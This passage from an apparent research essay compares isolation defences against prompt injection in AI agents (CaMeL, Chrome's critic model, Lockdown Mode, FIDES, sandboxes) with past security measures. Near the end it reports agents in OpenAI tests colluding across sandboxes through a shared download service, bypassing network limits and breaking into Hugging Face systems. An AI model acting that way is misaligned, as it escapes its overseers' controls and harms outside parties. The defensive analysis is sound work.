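A sandbox also limits harm that doesn't come from prompt injection. Anthropic names three sources of risk: users who ask for something harmful, models that do something nobody asked for, and outside attackers. Designs like CaMeL mainly address the attackers. CaMeL's planner treats a careless user request as trusted, whereas a sandbox confines the damage to the same folder whoever caused it. Companies may therefore have good reasons to build a sandbox first, even if they think full separation would work.

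### A second model in Chrome

For its Chrome agent, Google borrowed from the research designs without adopting them. The agent's planner reads web pages, and Parker (2025) acknowledges in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that this makes it "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection". Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which Parker says was partly inspired by the dual-model pattern and CaMeL.

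Before the agent acts, the critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. The critic approves the action if it serves the user's goal and rejects it otherwise. After a rejection, the planner gets feedback and tries again. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

CaMeL keeps hostile text away from the model that plans actions, while Chrome keeps it away from the critic, the model that approves them. Chrome's planner can therefore change its plan when a page has unexpected content. But hostile text can also influence which actions the planner proposes, so Chrome gives up control-flow integrity and its protection depends partly on the critic's judgement.

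Google also limits which sites the agent may use for a task. In the full design, some sites are read-only, and on others the agent can also click and type. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the agent could read the recipe site and add items to a basket on a shop's site, but it couldn't use the user's bank site. A separate check, which isn't exposed to web content either, decides which sites are relevant. Chrome can also hide parts of a page from the agent if they come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements.

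Google first released a weaker version of its design, partly to keep the agent useful. That version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Parker explains that it is hard to balance security and usefulness before seeing how the limits affect people's tasks, and that Google will adjust those limits to reduce "unnecessary friction".

The agent doesn't lose any whole category of work, but it interrupts its user at several points. It asks before visiting banking or medical sites and before signing in with a saved password, which the model never receives. It also tries to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message. For the Project X summary, the user would probably have to approve the email to the manager.

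Other companies use checking models mainly to replace human approvals. Anthropic does this with an automated check for Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex has an optional reviewer agent but leaves approvals with the user by default.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is the clearest example of giving up features for security. OpenAI announced it in February for organisations such as companies, schools and health providers, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). In June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts too, and it remains optional.

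The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes:

- ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so results may be old or missing.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from the web, and agent mode, which carries out tasks online, are off.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies and can't fetch them from the web.
- It can't download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.
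- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor can't use the network.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also stops ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or making changes through connected apps when doing so would conflict with the mode's protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. Codex has separate network settings.

All of this targets the last step of data theft, in which information leaves the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still cause ChatGPT to give a wrong answer. Willison, who named the lethal trifecta, wrote of the approach in June, "This looks really good to me" (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI Help*).

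Because this method switches off whole features, ChatGPT on a personal account might be unable to read the live mailbox or send the summary in the Project X task. A company's administrator could allow email to colleagues, which is acceptable under OpenAI's guidance only if everyone who will see the result is trusted. FIDES could send the same summary without an exception because it checks each message.

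OpenAI says Lockdown Mode "is not necessary for most users" and aims it at people such as executives and security teams. That shows OpenAI doesn't expect most people to accept the lost features, though they might accept a more selective design.

### Labels for developers who switch them on

FIDES began as a research paper. Since May 2026, it has been part of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit that developers use to build their own agents. Microsoft marks FIDES as experimental, and developers have to enable it.

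The developer labels each data source, specifies what each tool may accept, and decides whether a forbidden call fails or goes to a person for approval.

FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner by default, but developers can turn this off and rely on the policy checks alone, which avoids a second model call. Microsoft recommends leaving FIDES out altogether if all the data comes from one trusted source, the agent can't do anything consequential, or the developer is still building a prototype.

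The product makes one choice that favours convenience over security. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public. Kravchenko and colleagues made the opposite choice in APPA. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default. Microsoft also lists label creep as a limitation.

In June 2026, Microsoft described a similar experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Users have to switch on a hidden option, and the policies cover only selected tools from GitHub's own connector. Microsoft doesn't say how many people use either version.

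Smaller companies have sold these ideas too. Archestra's product gives each session a label that records how trustworthy its content is and who may see it. The label can only become stricter, and each tool has a rule about which labels it accepts. This design resembles the basic planner that Costa and colleagues compared with FIDES, so an agent that relied on this label alone would probably suffer from label creep in long sessions.

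The start-up AI Sequrity Company came closest to selling CaMeL itself. Its team included Ilia Shumailov and Edoardo Debenedetti, who helped develop CaMeL, and Hanna Foerster, who worked on the version for computer screens. Sequrity's *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents* presents CaMeL's two-model design as the starting point for the company's own agents. Sequrity is now winding down, according to its home page.

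### Why the strictest designs have spread slowly

Engineering effort is the best-documented obstacle. To connect a new service to Microsoft's labelling system, developers have to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that labels its results, and write or choose a policy for it. A sandbox needs only one set of file and network limits, which apply to every command run inside it, including commands nobody anticipated.

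Microsoft suggests a method that takes much less labelling work because it uses descriptions many tools already carry. For example, the system could label everything from the open web untrusted and everything behind a login private. Such broad labels would block harmless actions more often, making the agent less useful. A company could avoid some of that loss by paying engineers to write more precise labels.

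In Anthropic's products, widely used isolation software held up well, and the flaws were in the components Anthropic had built around it. Anthropic advises other developers to "be wary of custom components". A CaMeL-style interpreter is a custom component that has to track every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found mistakes in the original. A company could invest heavily in such a design and still get weaker protection than it expected.

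Effort alone doesn't explain why Google let the planner read web content, however, since Google also built a critic, a system for limiting sites, several kinds of confirmation and a detector for malicious pages. Parker doesn't say why, but the likely reason is that a browser agent has to respond to pages nobody has seen before. CaMeL-NOVA, whose planner never sees the screen, failed most tasks in later tests. Researchers didn't publish the more successful designs, which show the planner part of the page, until 2026, after Google had described Chrome's design.

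Lost usefulness is therefore a convincing explanation for browser agents and for Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI says comes "at the expense of disabling or limiting some useful features". It is less convincing for coding agents, because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default even though it reduces interruptions, while Codex has a comparable sandbox on by default. Compatibility may better explain that difference, since Claude Code's sandbox needs extra software on Linux and doesn't support Windows directly. None of these companies reports how many real tasks its agent completes with each safeguard on and off, so how much usefulness is lost outside benchmarks is unknown.

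There is less evidence for weak demand. Sequrity's closure fits that explanation, but the notice gives neither a date nor a reason, and start-ups close for many reasons unrelated to their customers. About a year earlier, its founder considered the problem it set out to solve serious. In the abstract of *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?*, Shumailov (2025) writes that prompt injection makes agents "hard in practice" to deploy.

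Investors are still funding other kinds of agent security. SecurityWeek's *Capsule Security Emerges From Stealth With $7 Million in Funding* describes a start-up that monitors running agents and intervenes when they behave abnormally. In a Deloitte survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature system for governing them. Trent AI, another security start-up, cited the survey to promote its product, and the reported figures don't measure whether companies would pay for isolation.

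Customers seem reluctant to buy a product that makes them rebuild their agents. A monitor can watch an existing agent, whereas full separation changes how the agent plans. Sequrity apparently ran into this problem too. Its *Available Features in Single-LLM Architecture* describes a weaker, single-model version designed mainly for compatibility with existing systems. If this reluctance explains slow sales, the obstacle is again engineering effort, this time by the customer.

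Demand for agent access is strong. Anthropic writes that in mid-2025 it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. By May 2026, that access was routine, and Anthropic says it made its developers more productive. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but a single failure could do more damage. Anthropic accepted that because it would also have given up more than before by not using the agents.

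This change makes hard limits more valuable because there is more to protect, but it also increases the value of the work those limits prevent. Anthropic has responded with sandboxes and checking models, and still lets the planner read untrusted text. In April 2026, however, it held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great.

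## Earlier security measures that stopped costing usefulness, and ones that did not

Several security measures that are now standard seemed impractical at first, so the loss of usefulness measured in today's isolation designs may not last. Encryption once cut a web server's capacity by a factor of three or more, and now almost every website uses it. Other measures remained burdensome for years, for various reasons.

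### Costs that faster hardware could absorb

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. In the early 2000s, Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach measured how much it slowed web servers in *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers*. They bought two books from Amazon, recorded the pattern of encrypted requests, and replayed it against a test server. They also replayed 100,000 requests from their department's website. Encryption cut the number of requests the server could handle by a factor of 3.4 to 9.

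Website owners bought extra servers or special accelerator devices to run HTTPS. According to an article on InfoQ, the expense made HTTPS "a selective or premium choice". Amazon, for example, encrypted only the payment and shipping pages.

In January 2010, Google switched all of Gmail to HTTPS without adding any machines. ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), the write-up of a talk on Google's work, reports that encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on Gmail's front-end servers and added less than 2% to network traffic. Processors had become much faster, and new Intel chips had built-in instructions for encryption. Programmers had also improved the software. Google's engineers, for example, cut the memory a common encryption library used per connection from about 50 KB to 5 KB. The improvement since the early 2000s is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because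 a mail service does much more work besides encryption than the simple server in the earlier test. Website owners also had to buy certificates until Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free ones in 2015.

Encryption used processor time but rarely stopped a website from doing anything, so cheaper processor time solved most of the problem.

Better hardware has helped less with Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of attack on processors disclosed in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache that an attacker's program can use to work out secret data. Most of the fixes add work whenever the processor crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the operating system.

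*Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) measured how much the fixes slowed several generations of chips. On tasks that use the operating system heavily, the slowdown fell from over 30% on older chips to less than 3% on newer ones, mainly because the newer chips no longer needed some of the fixes that slowed them most. On a test of JavaScript, the language of web pages, the slowdown stayed at about 20%, because those fixes guard against attacks that still worked on the newest processors. Chip makers are unlikely to give up guessing ahead, because it makes processors much faster.

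New variants also keep requiring fixes that slow computers down. *ChangeLog 6.12.47* (2025), a list of changes to Linux, includes a fix for an attack called VMScape and warns that it will slow some virtual machines. Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* (2026) found an Intel laptop chip running at 93% of its speed two years earlier and named a later Spectre fix as one possible cause. According to a daily.dev summary of other recent tests, Intel's Panther Lake chips still need several Spectre fixes, but the fixes slow them much less than they slow older chips.

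Some developers have removed protections to regain speed. Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) reports that Ubuntu dropped the Spectre fixes from Intel's software for computing on graphics chips, making the software up to 20% faster. Intel and Ubuntu's security teams had agreed that the fixes in the operating system's core were enough.

### A boundary that websites already had

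Chrome's Site Isolation is probably the closest precedent for agent isolation, because it also changed the architecture of a program that handles untrusted content. A web page often contains frames from other sites, such as advertisements. Chrome used to run them in the same operating-system process as the rest of the page, so an attacker who exploited a browser bug or the Spectre processor flaw could read another site's data. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google separated sites into different processes. The work took five years, and about 350 contributors added or changed some 450,000 lines of code.

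Site Isolation made Chrome use 9–13% more memory. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start showing content, except when people used the back and forward buttons, where they took up to 28% longer.

Chrome's engineers kept most websites working by choosing security boundaries that matched how sites already behaved. Earlier research browsers had isolated each origin, which is roughly a single server address. Chrome isolates whole sites instead, such as everything under example.com, because on up to 13.4% of page loads a page changes its origin while it runs. Chrome also tries to keep sensitive files from other sites out of a page's process. Relying on each file's declared type alone would have blocked 20% of responses, because many sites mislabel their scripts, so Chrome also checks the start of the file and blocks less than 1%. Scripts and images from other sites remain unprotected.

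Site Isolation also let Chrome undo two emergency defences against Spectre that had made browsers less useful. Browsers had disabled a way for parts of a web application to share memory, which disrupted programs such as AutoCAD, and had added checks to JavaScript that slowed some work by up to 15%.

Google accepted weaker protection on phones, which have less memory. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) explains that Chrome for Android at first isolated only sites where users enter passwords.

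### Writing new code in a safer language

Programs written in C and C++ can read or write parts of memory they shouldn't, and attackers often exploit such mistakes. Rust is a language whose compiler rejects most such code. Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust while leaving much of the old code in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

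Rust seems to have made Android's developers more productive too. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison used changes of similar size, and many developers work in both languages. But the choice of language wasn't random, so Rust code may have gone into easier parts of the system. The figures also leave out the time people spent learning Rust.

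Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as Android's C and C++ code, but this is his least certain figure. It rests on a single bug, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines of Rust. People have also had less time to find bugs in the Rust code because it is newer.

### Prompts and policies that stayed a burden

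Windows Vista shifted part of the burden of security to its users. Before Vista, most home computers had a single account with full administrator rights, and many developers assumed their programs could change anything. Vista introduced User Account Control, which gave programs fewer rights and prompted the user before any change to the system.

In the first months, 775,312 different programs triggered prompts, and half of all sessions included at least one. Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, reported in *User Account Control* that the number of programs had fallen to 168,149 by August 2008. Software makers had changed their programs to need fewer rights. The share of sessions with a prompt fell to 33%, partly because people install less software once they have set up a computer.

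Users still didn't pay much attention to the prompts. They approved 89% in the original Vista and 91% after an update, almost the same rate as Claude Code's users. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain why they had seen a prompt.

Most people still left User Account Control (UAC) on. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) found it enabled in 88% of consumer sessions, contradicting a magazine editor who had written that most users turned it off almost immediately. For Windows 7, Microsoft promised nearly a third fewer prompts, according to Computerworld. It reduced them partly by no longer asking, by default, when people changed Windows' own settings, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Participants in Microsoft's tests also understood redesigned prompts much better, and 83% could say why they had appeared.

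SELinux, a security system for Linux, put the burden on administrators instead. It stops a program from doing anything that a written policy doesn't allow, so a server can fail when someone moves a folder or installs unusual software. Many administrators switched it off. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, but installation guides for other software long recommended doing so. Android uses the same mechanism with little trouble for its users, because Google and phone makers write the policies for a fixed set of system programs.

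The older military systems with label creep had a similar problem. Their rules suited organisations that already classified documents, and few others would accept the restrictions.

### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

SQL injection is the most encouraging precedent, since it also involves data that a computer treats as a command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries (the prepared statements described earlier), which add almost no overhead when the program runs. The main drawback was extra work for programmers, and libraries that build queries safely have removed much of it.

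Even so, adoption was slow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010. A decade of data leaks then led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

But he calls the comparison between the two attacks "dangerous". A parameterised query enforces a distinction that databases already make between instructions and data, but language models make no such distinction. He suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting the harm it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

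Isolation designs avoid this difficulty by placing the security boundary outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program. CaMeL, for example, keeps untrusted data out of the plan even if its quarantined model confuses that data with instructions.

David C doesn't really dispute this. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on them. He argues that nobody can fix the model itself, which leaves open whether the system around it can be secure.

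A more serious problem with the comparison is that an agent sometimes has to take its commands from the data. A programmer normally knows which query to run before any data arrives. The same is true of the Project X summary, but Alice's agent has to read her to-do list to find out what to do. Database programmers face a mild version of this problem when users can choose which column to sort by, since a parameter can't supply a column name. They usually check the choice against a fixed list, but that would offer little protection for errands like Alice's that could require any tool.

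Web pages routinely run new instructions from elsewhere by loading scripts from other sites, and browsers can restrict what those scripts do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out two differences between these scripts and the instructions an agent finds in a document. A script usually comes from a known web address, and the page's owner has decided to include it. An agent often can't tell who wrote an instruction, and perhaps no one decided in advance that the agent should follow it.

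Separating instructions from data doesn't stop every attack either. A parameterised query will still store a false address. Processors that block data from running as code didn't end memory attacks, because attackers learned to combine pieces of code already in the program. Branch steering is similar, since the attacker uses steps that the planner wrote.

### What the cheaper measures had in common

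When a security measure came to reduce usefulness only slightly, it usually fitted a boundary that programs already had, specialists did most of the work once for everyone, and the safe option became the default. In some cases, faster or redesigned hardware made up for the overhead. The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

| Measure | Existing boundary? | Specialists did the work once? | On by default? | Hardware helped? | Main remaining cost |
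|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | Yes | Mostly | Eventually | Yes | Very little |
| Parameterised queries | Yes | Mostly | Eventually | Not needed | Very little |
| Site Isolation | Mostly | Yes | On desktops | No | Memory |
| Rust in Android | Mostly | Partly | For much new code | No | Learning the language |
| Meltdown and Spectre fixes | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Partly | Speed on some tasks |
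| Vista's prompts | No | No | Yes | No | Users' attention |
| SELinux on servers | Often not | Partly | On some systems | No | Administrators' time |
| Military labelling systems | Only for classified work | No | Where required | No | Blocked work |

These conditions don't guarantee success. The Spectre fixes met most of them and still slow some work down. Turning a measure on by default doesn't by itself prevent a loss of usefulness, as Vista's users found, although it did give software makers a reason to fix their programs.

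Coding agents are well suited to sandboxing because operating systems already separate folders and network connections, and a sandbox can use those boundaries. The sandbox in Claude Code reduces permission prompts. Many offices have lists of who may read each document, which could supply confidentiality labels.

An existing boundary between trusted and untrusted text is harder to find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from, as a browser does. But a hostile review on a shop's page comes from the shop's own site, so it would get the same label as the "Buy" button. A colleague's email can likewise contain text copied from a stranger.

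Specialists could do some of the work once for many users. One company can build an interpreter for all its customers, and the maker of a calendar service could publish labels for its tools. But each company still has to decide who may receive its invoices, which seems closer to adjusting SELinux policy on a server than to using a phone that comes with the policy already written.

Defaults currently discourage adoption of the strictest designs, since developers have to switch FIDES on. If popular agents required labels, toolmakers would have a reason to supply them, just as Vista's prompts gave software makers a reason to change programs that triggered them. Until then, developers who want labels have to write many of them themselves.

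Web encryption is a useful precedent for the extra tokens and the waiting, but not for tasks that a policy blocks.

Site Isolation may be a better guide, because its engineers accepted weaker protection wherever full protection would have broken too many websites. Agent developers have started to do the same. Google lets Chrome's planner read web pages, and FIDES can let through short answers from untrusted text. If people eventually stop noticing that isolation makes agents less useful, one reason may be that the designs in common use guarantee less security than CaMeL does.

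A familiar security boundary can also have flaws. After Site Isolation's release, researchers reported bugs that let an attacker's page share a process with another site. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a worse failure in OpenAI's internal tests, where agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for downloading software. They also used the service to get around their network restrictions, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper attributes the failure to incomplete enforcement, since nobody had limited the service to its intended purpose.

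### How much eight cases can predict

We can't estimate from these cases how likely it is that agents can eventually be isolated with little loss of usefulness. The cases are well known, and their outcomes were known before anyone compared them. Developers are less likely to have published figures on measures they tried briefly and abandoned, so a list of famous cases probably makes success look too common. With only eight cases, several other sets of conditions would fit the outcomes just as well.

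Much of the evidence also comes from companies describing their own work. Google supplied the figures for Gmail, Chrome and Android, and Microsoft supplied those for Vista. Microsoft's results are easier to believe because they were unflattering, but no outside group checked either company's main figures.

These cases show that early measurements of a security measure's overhead can be a poor guide to its later overhead. Web server tests from the early 2000s, for example, were a very poor guide to Gmail's overhead in 2010. But anyone who expected new processors to remove all the slowdown from Spectre defenses would also have been wrong. Even successful changes can take a long time. Site Isolation took a large team five years, and SQL injection remained common long after programmers knew how to prevent it.

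Direct measurements would be more informative than further historical comparisons. Google compared equal-sized groups of general Chrome users with and without Site Isolation, so it could measure the feature's overhead in ordinary browsing. An agent developer could test an isolation design the same way, counting completed tasks and approvals as well as measuring computing overhead.
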